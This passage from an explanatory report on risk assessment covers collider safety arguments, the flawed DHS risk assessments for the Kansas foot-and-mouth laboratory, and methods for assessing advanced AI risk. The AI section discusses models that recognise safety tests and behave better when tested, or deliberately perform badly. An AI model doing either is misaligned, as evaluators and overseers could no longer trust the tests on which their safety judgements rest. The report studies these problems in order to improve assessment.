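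Ord and colleagues cite this episode as proof that RHIC ran for five years on a flawed safety report. Their criticism is fair for vacuum decay, but the report's strangelet limits relied on evidence from the Moon and other stars, which observer selection affects much less. RHIC's safe record since 2000 adds little evidence, because by the rule of three, 25 years without a disaster rule out only an annual risk above 12 per cent, and no one would have survived to observe a disaster.

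### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Before the LHC started, the main public fear was that it would make microscopic black holes. It could do so only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity far stronger at very short distances. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave several reasons why such black holes would be harmless, most of them meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

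| Reason for safety | What would have to be true for it to fail |
| --- | --- |
| Tiny black holes evaporate almost instantly | The theory of Hawking radiation is wrong, and so is a more general quantum argument that they must decay |
| Most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and the Earth or Sun would have stopped them without being destroyed | Black holes lose their charge quickly but do not evaporate |
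| Neutral ones would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left | Gravity stays unusually strong out to about 20 nanometres |
| Cosmic rays would have made them in white dwarfs (dense, burnt-out stars) and destroyed these long ago | The calculations of how black holes form, stop or grow there are badly wrong |
| The same applies to neutron stars, which are denser still | Cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, and high-energy neutrinos are missing or behave oddly |

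The third and fourth reasons overlap. The white dwarf argument rules out dangerous black holes if gravity stays strong beyond about 1.5 nanometres, so it covers, with a margin, every case in which black holes could consume the Earth quickly. Old white dwarfs are also better evidence than the Earth and Sun, because people would still be alive to notice if the white dwarfs were missing.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The formula shows why nobody should use that figure as the probability of disaster. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were equally small, the total would be 10⁻²⁴, or 10¹⁶ times Mangano's figure.

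Physicists have to repeat the analysis for each more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did so in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They included ways for black holes to form in space that earlier studies had not considered.

### Is the correction too powerful?

Critics of the formula can object that nobody knows P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Different guesses give very different answers:

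| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.65 |

Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they work backwards. If the public would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it too bold to assume so low a chance without a further argument.

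Their caution seems somewhat excessive for the LHC. If a safety argument turns out to be worthless, readers still have the reasons they had before it to doubt a disaster. Most physicists thought it unlikely that the LHC could make black holes, and a mistake in the white dwarf calculation would not make black holes any more likely. A figure well below 0.15 per cent is therefore defensible, provided that the reasons for it do not depend on the theory that might be wrong.

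Guessed probabilities can also mislead. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the makers of the first atomic bomb would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the project's analysis that could have produced such a number, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made it up. Assessors who have to guess should show the result for several values, as in the table.

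A second objection, also raised about mirror life, is that the method would forbid almost everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects pencils to disaster, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works less well for colliders, because critics have described a mechanism. Kent answers that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk, so a strict standard would have delayed the collider rather than banned it. Kent also concedes that a collider might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and a fair comparison has to include small chances of great benefit.

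*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry, usually called "Pascal's mugging", and argues that it has little bearing on AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

A third objection is that greater uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. Rearranging the formula shows when it would:

P(*X*) − P(*X*|*A*) = P(not *A*) × [P(*X*|not *A*) − P(*X*|*A*)].

The correction lowers the estimate only if a flawed argument would make the catastrophe *less* likely than the report says. A reported risk of one in a billion can fall almost no further. In the example above, the correction could lower the estimate by at most one in a million million, but could raise it by as much as 1 in 1,000. (Ord and colleagues make this point in words, but the printed sentence has P(*X*|*A*) where it needs P(*X*|not *A*).) The objection is stronger against a cautious upper bound,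 because the true risk may already be far below it. For example, adding a correction of one in a million to the true risk would probably still leave it below the Moon bound of 1 in 100,000.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. They suppose a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

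### When a second argument helps

Assessors can reduce the remaining doubt by finding a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the arguments are flawed, the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

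Two arguments that share a possible flaw lose most of this gain, just as safeguards do when they share a power supply. Suppose a tenth of each argument's 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed comes from an assumption they both use. The chance that both are flawed is then 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the chance for independent arguments.

The strangelet arguments were less independent than they seemed. Both the Moon argument and the star argument required the number of heavy nuclei among high-energy cosmic rays. Nobody had measured this for nuclei heavier than iron and nickel at anything near RHIC's energy, so both groups extrapolated from lower energies. Both limits could also miss a kind of strangelet that emerged only at low speed and decayed before it reached a star. Kent also warns that the theoretical case and the evidence from space are not independent,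 because physicists need theory to work out what a strangelet would have done to the Moon.

The argument that black holes are safe is stronger because losing charge and evaporating follow from similar quantum principles. Black holes would be dangerous only if they lost their charge but did not evaporate, and if those principles are wrong, both processes will probably fail together. The black holes would then keep their charge, and the Earth and Sun would have been stopping similar ones made by cosmic rays for billions of years. The white dwarf and neutron star arguments are not fully independent of each other, because they come from the same two physicists and use the same methods to estimate how many black holes cosmic rays would make and how fast these would grow.

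Different checks catch different errors. Jaffe and colleagues recalculated the rate of cosmic-ray collisions in space and got the same answer as Dar and colleagues, which makes a calculation error less likely but does not address short-lived strangelets. Finding a model error requires a different model, and guarding against a theory error requires an argument that does not use the theory. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a method on smaller, more common accidents and having a "red team" argue that the danger is real.

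Having people with different interests check an argument helps, but it is not enough. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, where Dar and colleagues did their work, so their finding that RHIC was safe did not serve their own laboratory. Yet they were also particle physicists and made much the same mistake as the Brookhaven reviewers about how small a risk has to be to be acceptable.

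## Having the assessment checked by others

The people who left a scenario off an event tree usually also decided that the tree was complete, so asking them to look again seldom helps. They may also know which answer the organisation paying for the work would prefer. Outsiders know of other failures and have less to lose by reporting that a number has no support.

### Ways to check an assessment

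The most basic check is to trace each number to its source. In the example of the invented laboratory, a reviewer would trace the cabinet's 1 in 100 figure to the manufacturer's test, which covered only new cabinets. This takes more patience than expertise, and it catches figures that the authors misread or took from conditions unlike the real ones.

Reviewers can also repeat the calculation from the stated inputs, without using the original software. If they get a different answer, somebody has made a mistake or the report has left out a step. Repeating the calculation won't reveal a wrong input, because both calculations will use it.

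Reviewers can test whether the authors missed evidence by running an independent search. This works best if they search before reading the authors' reference list, since otherwise they will tend to find the same sources. They can then use the overlap between their list and the authors' to estimate how much evidence both searches missed, subject to the cautions given earlier.

A red team is a group assigned to argue that the danger is real. Ordinary reviewers tend to follow the report and check whether each step has support, so they may never notice a missing step. A red team starts from the disaster and works backward. Asked to find a way, on paper, for an organism to escape the invented laboratory, it would look for a single event that defeats both the cabinet and the room, and would soon reach the shared power supply. Finding a route shows that escape is possible but not how likely it is,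 so the assessors still have to add the route to the tree and estimate its probability. If a red team finds nothing in a week, that is only weak evidence that no route exists.

Large assessments have too many inputs for reviewers to check them all. Suppose a report uses 600 numbers and reviewers trace 60, chosen at random, without finding a mistake. Nearly 30 of the 600 could still be wrong, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. It makes sense for reviewers to trace the numbers that most affect the answer first, and then a few at random so that the authors can't predict which numbers will be checked.

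### A foot-and-mouth laboratory in Kansas

The National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is the American government's replacement for an ageing animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, off New York. Its planned work included foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious disease of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. According to the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, the United States has been free of the disease since 1929, and the law has barred the live virus from the mainland since 1937 unless the Secretary of Agriculture permits it. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the site.

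The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose Manhattan, Kansas, in January 2009. That year, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office concluded that DHS had not effectively described how the risk differed between the mainland and an island. Congress then ordered DHS to assess the risk at the Kansas site, ordered the Research Council to review the result, and withheld construction money until the review was finished.

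In its June 2010 assessment, DHS called the laboratory's risk "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus reaching the country some other way. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) pointed out that DHS had never estimated that other risk, so it had no basis for the comparison. DHS had also given no total risk for the laboratory's expected life of 50 years. The reviewers combined DHS's own estimates for all the escape routes over that period and found a nearly 70 per cent chance of a release that infected animals outside, with losses of $9 billion to $50 billion.

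News accounts differ about who produced the 70 per cent figure. Government Executive's *Panel* and KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Still Anyone's Guess* attribute it to DHS's assessment, while Ziegler's *N-BAF Report Cuts Risk of Pathogen Exposure* credits the National Academy of Sciences. Fox News' *Report questions safety of planned biodefense lab* correctly attributes the calculation to the Research Council, which used DHS's figures. Fox News gives DHS's estimate as about 2 per cent a year. Over 50 years, that comes to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. A total of 70 per cent requires only 2.4 per cent a year, so the two figures agree within rounding.

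A DHS spokesman called the result a "cumulative worst-case scenario" that ignored safety measures still to come. The objection about safety measures was reasonable, because DHS had assessed the risk when the design was only 15 per cent complete. But a lifetime risk has to be cumulative, and the inputs were not worst-case. The reviewers thought the true risk could be well above 70 per cent, partly because DHS had left out the washing of animal pens, which puts virus into the air. DHS had also overlooked a nearby football stadium and the veterinary college next door, which regularly receives sick animals.

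### From 70 per cent to 0.11 per cent

Congress made DHS try again. The new assessment arrived in February 2012 with a total risk about 600 times lower.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage of the design | 15% complete | 65% complete |
| Risk over 50 years | Nearly 70%, calculated by the reviewers | 0.11%, calculated by DHS |
| Likeliest causes of a release | Contaminated objects, and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
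| Respirators around infected animals | Not assumed | Always worn |
| Research Council's verdict | "Not entirely adequate or valid" | Much improved, but still inadequate |

The two percentages describe slightly different events. The Research Council reports the 70 per cent as the chance of a release that causes an infection, and the 0.11 per cent as the chance of an accidental release. This difference cannot explain the fall, because a release that causes an infection cannot be more likely than a release of any kind.

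Some of the fall came from better building design. The Department of Homeland Security lists duplicate systems for exhaust air and waste, and containment areas that meet a tornado-resistance standard like the nuclear industry's. The 2010 reviewers had objected that the plans omitted backup air filters to save money. Two years later, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* found that the newer plans had dealt with the earlier design concerns.

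The rest came from assumptions, most clearly the one about respirators. Workers who breathed in virus and carried it out accounted for about half of the original 70 per cent. DHS now assumed that everyone near infected animals would always wear a respirator. If that route accounted for half the expected escapes, removing it would still leave a risk of about 45 per cent, so DHS needed much larger reductions elsewhere to get to 0.11 per cent.

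In *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), the National Research Council suspected that DHS had introduced the respirator rule because of the 2010 result. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere do not require respirators. In experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright in England, showering and changing clothes was enough to stop people from carrying a couple of strains from one animal room to another. This evidence also counts against the 70 per cent figure, about half of which depended on people carrying the virus out in their airways. The Research Council never revised that figure, which is best read as what DHS's 2010 inputs implied rather than as a good estimate of the danger.

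### What the reviewers found when they traced the numbers

The 2012 assessment put the failure rate of respirators at 2.5 per cent and cited a published study. The reviewers found that the study covered workers after Hurricane Katrina, among whom the failure rate was about 75 per cent. DHS's contractors had apparently started from a rate of 25 per cent for badly fitting masks and divided it by ten, because the laboratory would require masks to fit. The reviewers give the published rate as 75 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another, even though they criticise the assessment for citing only one study of mask failure. Either rate is at least ten times the one DHS used.

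The contractors relied on two sources for the amount of virus that infected animals breathe out, and left out at least four studies that had found much higher concentrations. For spills, they assumed about 36,000 infectious units per millilitre, when laboratory cultures typically contain between 100,000 and 10 million. The reviewers thought this figure was at least a hundred times too low for the most common daily work. It resulted from a choice of cell type that the contractors had justified with one paper from 1966. An independent search by anyone who knew the field would have found all of this unretrieved evidence.

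Repeating the calculation exposed another fault, in how the contractors averaged uncertain quantities. They gave each quantity's low, middle and high values weights of 5, 90 and 5 per cent, which the reviewers called "purely ad hoc". This method understates the mean, and the error grows with the uncertainty. For a lognormal quantity whose 90 per cent range runs from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, the true mean is about 50 times the median, but the method gives about 6 times.

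The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) adds several faults that affected the whole assessment:

- The calculation treated every event as independent of every other, and some of the event trees had no branch for a power failure.
- For at least one route, DHS assumed that its workers would make several times fewer errors than similar workers in similar laboratories, with little justification.
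- The only uncertainty in the results was chance variation. The assessment made no comprehensive allowance for lack of knowledge, so its results looked more precise than they were.
- Where sources disagreed, the contractors sometimes chose the lowest figure, yet they described their inputs as conservative.

When assessors multiply factors together, modest errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If three factors are each ten times too low, their product is a thousand times too low, which is about the size of the drop in estimated annual risk between 2010 and 2012. This does not prove the drop was spurious, since the design had improved and nobody recalculated the risk with better inputs, but readers could not tell how much of the drop was real.

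### Errors in both directions

The reviewers also found mistakes that made the risk look too high. The contractors had based their earthquake estimate on slow ground shaking that has little effect on a low building, which made a damaging earthquake seem about 20 times too likely. They had also ignored the building's strength when assessing both earthquakes and tornadoes.

Ron Trewyn, Kansas State University's vice president for research, concluded that the true risk was probably below 0.11 per cent and that the reviewers were "quibbling over small numbers". He used only the half of their criticism that suited the university. Ziegler reports that Trewyn put the risk without earthquakes and tornadoes at 0.008 per cent. If that figure were 14 times too low, the total risk would be back at 0.11 per cent even if natural disasters posed no danger. The reviewers thought some of the individual inputs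 were too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Greg Baecher, an engineer at the University of Maryland who chaired the 2012 review, also doubted that the two kinds of risk could be separated. A technician makes more mistakes during an earthquake, and the assessment did not account for this. In KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment*, Baecher said that ignoring common causes could understate the risk "possibly by many factors of ten".

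One recent escape can be compared with these numbers. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on two farms near Pirbright, where a government institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus. The official review, Spratt (2007), reported "very little doubt" that the virus came from the institute or the company. DHS's 0.11 per cent works out at about one release in 46,000 years. At that rate, a hundred laboratories would together have a release about once in 460 years. One outbreak at an older site like Pirbright does not refute an estimate for a new building, but it is a good reason to ask for strong evidence for that estimate.

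### Why it was both better and inadequate

The Research Council called the 2012 assessment "a substantial improvement" because the method was now right. DHS had drawn event trees, listed 142 events that could lead to a release (a list the reviewers considered nearly complete), modelled tornadoes properly and given a total for the laboratory's lifetime. But too many of the inputs were unsound, so the Research Council found the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk.

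DHS's account of the review mentions the praise and describes the criticism as questions about the assumptions "used to capture the uncertainties of risk". It omits the reviewers' view that these assumptions had made the estimated risk too low.

### What reviewers need

The law gave the Research Council four months to review more than 1,300 pages. The reviewers said they could not examine every event tree, so they worked through at least three branch by branch and looked at parts of others. They found serious errors in what they checked, and nobody knows how many there were in the rest. DHS had been rushed too. The 2010 reviewers praised it for finishing in a "remarkably short time frame" but thought more time might have prevented some of the faults.

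**Access to data.** In 2010 the reviewers could not check DHS's results because they could not find out what numbers it had put into its model of how the disease would spread. In 2012 they could not verify many results because DHS had presented its methods and data poorly. Outside reviewers of AI developers' reports face a similar problem when a company withholds the evidence behind its conclusions. A sponsor can avoid most of this problem by giving reviewers the working files along with the report.

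**Independence from the sponsor.** In Kansas, the reviewer was partly independent of DHS. The law required DHS to contract with the National Academy of Sciences, so the agency under review was also the client. But Congress had chosen the reviewer, so DHS could not pick one more likely to give a favorable review.

The Research Council also commented on DHS's plan before the 2010 assessment began, and DHS accepted most of its recommendations. Advice is easier to follow when it comes early, but reviewers who help to shape a plan later judge their own advice. For the 2012 assessment, committee members could comment individually at early meetings, but the committee's terms ruled out joint advice. Neither committee seems to have judged DHS more leniently because of this early involvement.

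**Assessors should have to answer their reviewers' criticisms.** During the 2012 review, the committee sent DHS written questions, and DHS added its replies to the assessment. After the verdict, DHS promised only to deal with the criticisms as it continued to assess the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a better model. When an advisory committee commented by letter on the Commission staff's guidance in May 2006, the staff issued a revision that listed the changes made in response. For a risk estimate, a proper answer would also give the recalculated number or the reason for not changing it.

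### What review cannot do

Reviewers often come from the same profession as the authors and share its habits. The Research Council's objection to the respirator rule may be an example. The Council argued that foot-and-mouth laboratories worldwide manage without respirators and that experiments support this practice. But the experiments covered only a couple of strains, and in the same chapter it criticises DHS for ignoring how much strains differ. An outsider might have asked why a cheap precaution needed so much justification. The reviewers also could not check the risk of deliberate release, because both assessments covered only accidents.

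The Research Council was also limited to judging whether DHS had assessed the risk properly, not whether the laboratory was safe. There is a case for this restriction, since how much risk to accept is a political decision and four months was too short for reviewers to do their own assessment. But it left Congress with two rejected assessments and no estimate to replace them. When a reporter asked Baecher how the errors balanced out, he said "we don't know".

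Supporters of the laboratory could read that as permission. KCUR reports that the governor of Kansas and both its senators said the review had met Congress's requirements and it was time to build. They had a point about the law, which required DHS to submit a revised assessment and obtain a review but did not make construction depend on the reviewers' conclusions. The government built the laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, and formally opened it in May 2023.

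There is little systematic evidence on how often review changes an assessment's conclusion, and the famous cases are a biased sample because a review that finds nothing wrong attracts no attention. In Kansas, the 2010 review replaced "extremely low" with "more likely than not", and the design improved afterwards. The 2012 review made an estimate less credible but did not stop the project. The Lewis review rejected the Reactor Safety Study's error bands but could not correct its central estimate. After Kent's criticism, Brookhaven's physicists dropped a phrase but kept their conclusion. Repeated review has also changed how people work in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994) describes a working group that the agency set up in 1991 because a standing advisory committee had complained that the agency's staff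 used risk assessment inconsistently.

An assessment can also continue to be cited after reviewers have criticized it. Gryphon Scientific's *Supporting Information Event Tree Details and Probabilities* (2024), which explains how the company chose failure probabilities for laboratory accidents, cites the 2012 DHS assessment as a source. Gryphon may have used only the assessment's sounder parts, and there was little else to cite. But anyone who borrows a number from the assessment has to know about the review and look for it separately, which is a good reason to publish the two together.

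## Assessing advanced AI systems on incomplete evidence

The reviewers in Kansas assessed one building and one well-studied virus. Assessors of an advanced AI system must evaluate a general-purpose technology, and its developer may release a stronger version before they finish. They have no past AI catastrophe to learn from, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how the system behaves.

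### What each kind of evidence leaves out

AI risk assessments draw mainly on four kinds of evidence. Capability tests are the cheapest, and are usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a computer can score. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task relevant to harm by comparing people with and without the system. Incident records describe harm that has already happened, and experts supply estimates where nobody has measurements.

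| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests | Which tasks a system can do | Whether anyone will misuse the ability, and whether defences would stop them |
| Uplift studies | How much the system helps the people in the study | Most skilled attackers, real targets, and systems that do not exist yet |
| Incident records | Harm that has come to light | Hidden incidents, failed attempts, and often whether AI played a part |
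| Expert estimates | What informed people believe about the steps nobody has measured | Any check against events |

Murray and colleagues rank uplift studies among the most comprehensive evidence, but the studies are expensive, and each covers one AI system, which a newer one may soon replace. Some studies are impossible to run, such as one that would recruit a government's best hackers, give half of them an AI system and have them all attack real targets. Yet assessors may come to need uplift studies more. Jackson and colleagues, who report on a workshop of 22 specialists, expect that as attackers adopt AI, records of real attacks will no longer show what people can do without it. Controlled studies may then be the only way to measure what AI adds.

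### Why a test score is not a risk

A capability score covers only the start of the path to harm. Murray and colleagues cite a formula by Wisakanto and others that shows what is missing:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it).

Suppose a test proves that the ability exists, so that the first factor is 1. If the chance of misuse and the chance that misuse leads to harm could each be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the probability of harm is still somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, a 10,000-fold range.

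AI companies' safety policies rely mostly on capability thresholds, with safeguards added when a system scores above a certain level. The trigger is clear, but nobody has estimated the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss a danger that arises only when a system has two of them.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

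A test can establish an upper limit on a system's ability only if the system fails part of it. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

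When evaluators' own tests are too easy, they have to rely more on the developer. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

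A second problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous. A safe model passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model that does not recognise the test passes 10 per cent of the time. One pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Now suppose there is an even chance that a dangerous model recognises tests of this kind and behaves like a safe one. After one pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is 5.8 per cent. After ten passes it is still 5.3 per cent, because the extra tests share the same weakness, as safeguards do in a common-cause failure. Only a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, could lower the figure much further.

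Murray and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole risk models. If testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, because they put in too little effort or because the system deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of this to matter more than any other quantity in their calculations.

Incident records are also incomplete. Victims of cyberattacks often stay silent to protect their reputations, developers may publicise successes more than failures, and public lists of software flaws seldom record whether an attacker used AI. Missing incidents make the danger look smaller, but it can look larger when failed attempts go unrecorded. If attackers succeed in 10 of 1,000 attempts, their success rate is 1 per cent, but it appears to be 20 per cent if the record contains all 10 successes and only 40 of the failures.

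### From a scenario to annual losses

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, designed a six-step method to connect test scores to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cyberattacks, which have better records than most AI risks and cause harm that can be measured in a common unit, dollars.

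1. **Choose scenarios.** Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories they started from allow 560 combinations. They removed unrealistic and near-identical ones and kept nine, which range from fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments.
2. **Divide each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of several steps, and experts estimate each step on the assumption that the one before it succeeded.
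3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk without useful AI, based on past incidents and on data from governments and security companies. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators.** From 24 benchmarks the team picked two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests how well an AI system can deceive people, although some of the scenarios rely on deception.
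5. **Estimate what AI changes.** Experts consider a benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can do. They then estimate each quantity for attackers who have that system.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats. Using one expert at a time keeps an optimist's estimates together, so that they don't cancel against a pessimist's within a single run.

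In an invented example, 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20 per cent, the attempts per group by 25 per cent, the chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent and the damage per success by 20 per cent, the expected loss becomes 120 × 25 × 0.03 × $600,000 = $54 million. None of the four quantities rose by more than half, but the total is 2.7 times as large. A company that measured only the change in the chance of success would estimate a 50 per cent rise in losses.

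### What the cyber models found

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or keep it secret. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model simulate five experts. The section on expert judgement covers the general weaknesses of simulated experts.

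Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and rose further with AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increase across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

In the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation gave lower losses with AI than without. The simulated experts reasoned in part that clumsy AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But they also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean, so some of the apparent reduction came from the shape of the distributions rather than from AI's effect on attackers.

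In the small-business scenario, the human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, within 6 per cent of each other on average. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human estimates were not a reliable standard either. One human expert estimated that there would be a third as many attackers with AI as in the baseline without it, probably because they overlooked the baseline.

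Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the results support that advice. The method also works less well for catastrophes than for common crimes. It estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk, but if a type of attack has never happened, its observed rate is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so someone has to choose a starting rate without a record to base it on. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about average damage, so they may give too little weight to a rare attack that does enormous damage.

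### Bayesian networks and safety cases

The cyber models are simple Bayesian networks. Assessors can multiply the probabilities of the steps to find the chance of a successful attack, but they cannot use the outcome of one step to infer the chance of another. Jackson and colleagues compare these models with a fuller network that several of the same researchers proposed for judging whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a set level of risk. The fuller network includes defences as well as attacks, and assessors can update it when a test result or an incident report arrives.

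A Bayesian network can require many probabilities. An event that depends on three yes-or-no factors needs eight, one for each combination, and an event that depends on ten needs 1,024. When most of these would be guesses, a smaller model may be more reliable. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from that conclusion and divides it into claims that each need support, whereas a risk model follows events from cause to harm. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure to assess misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the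 company has considered enough threats. The second is a claim of completeness, which is as hard to prove here as it is for an event tree.

An argument that depends on many claims can support a confident conclusion only if each claim is very certain. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims, each 99 per cent certain, it is only 92 per cent certain. For the conclusion to be 99.9 per cent certain, each claim would have to be about 99.99 per cent certain. Applying this calculation to Anthropic's argument would be too harsh, because some of its claims concern safeguards that matter only if others fail.

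In one part of that argument, Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four weaker claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they have different weaknesses, so much depends on whether the claims are independent. But a model that recognised tests could undermine both the company's assessment of its current models and its experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

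Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases and risk models as complementary. A risk model can supply the probabilities for a claim such as "the remaining risk is low", while the safety case explains why those probabilities justify using the system.

### Partial coverage and shared abilities

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe pointed out that a risk model covering only some scenarios underestimates total expected harm, because the total is the sum of the expected harm from every scenario and none of these can be negative. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. It is still useful for comparing safeguards within the scenarios it covers.

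That argument assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios are right. The cyber models left out new defences and assumed attackers could get past every safeguard on the AI system. Both choices push the estimates up. The total could therefore overstate the risk from the nine scenarios while leaving out the risk from all others, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Most current risk models also treat their quantities as independent, partly because estimating how they are related takes so much work. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. But AI abilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next.

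Suppose an attack has four steps and AI systems succeed at each step half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, of the time. Now suppose that half of the systems are strong and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are weak and succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the attack succeeds

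0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33,

or a third of the time, five times as often. The cyber models avoid part of this error by estimating each step for a given level of AI ability and on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. They do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

### Checking parts of a model

Assessors usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens. They can check a flood model against flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of modeling them. Assessors can still test some parts of an AI catastrophe model.

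The most direct check is to compare an estimate for one step with a randomised uplift study of that step. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before the results of such studies are released, so that they cannot adjust them afterwards. Real-world data could also test one of their models, which implies that each attacker will carry out a common type of ransomware attack much more often once AI can do every BountyBench task. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it does not appear, the model is probably wrong, though a rise would be weaker evidence that the model is right, because AI and criminals' habits are both constantly changing.

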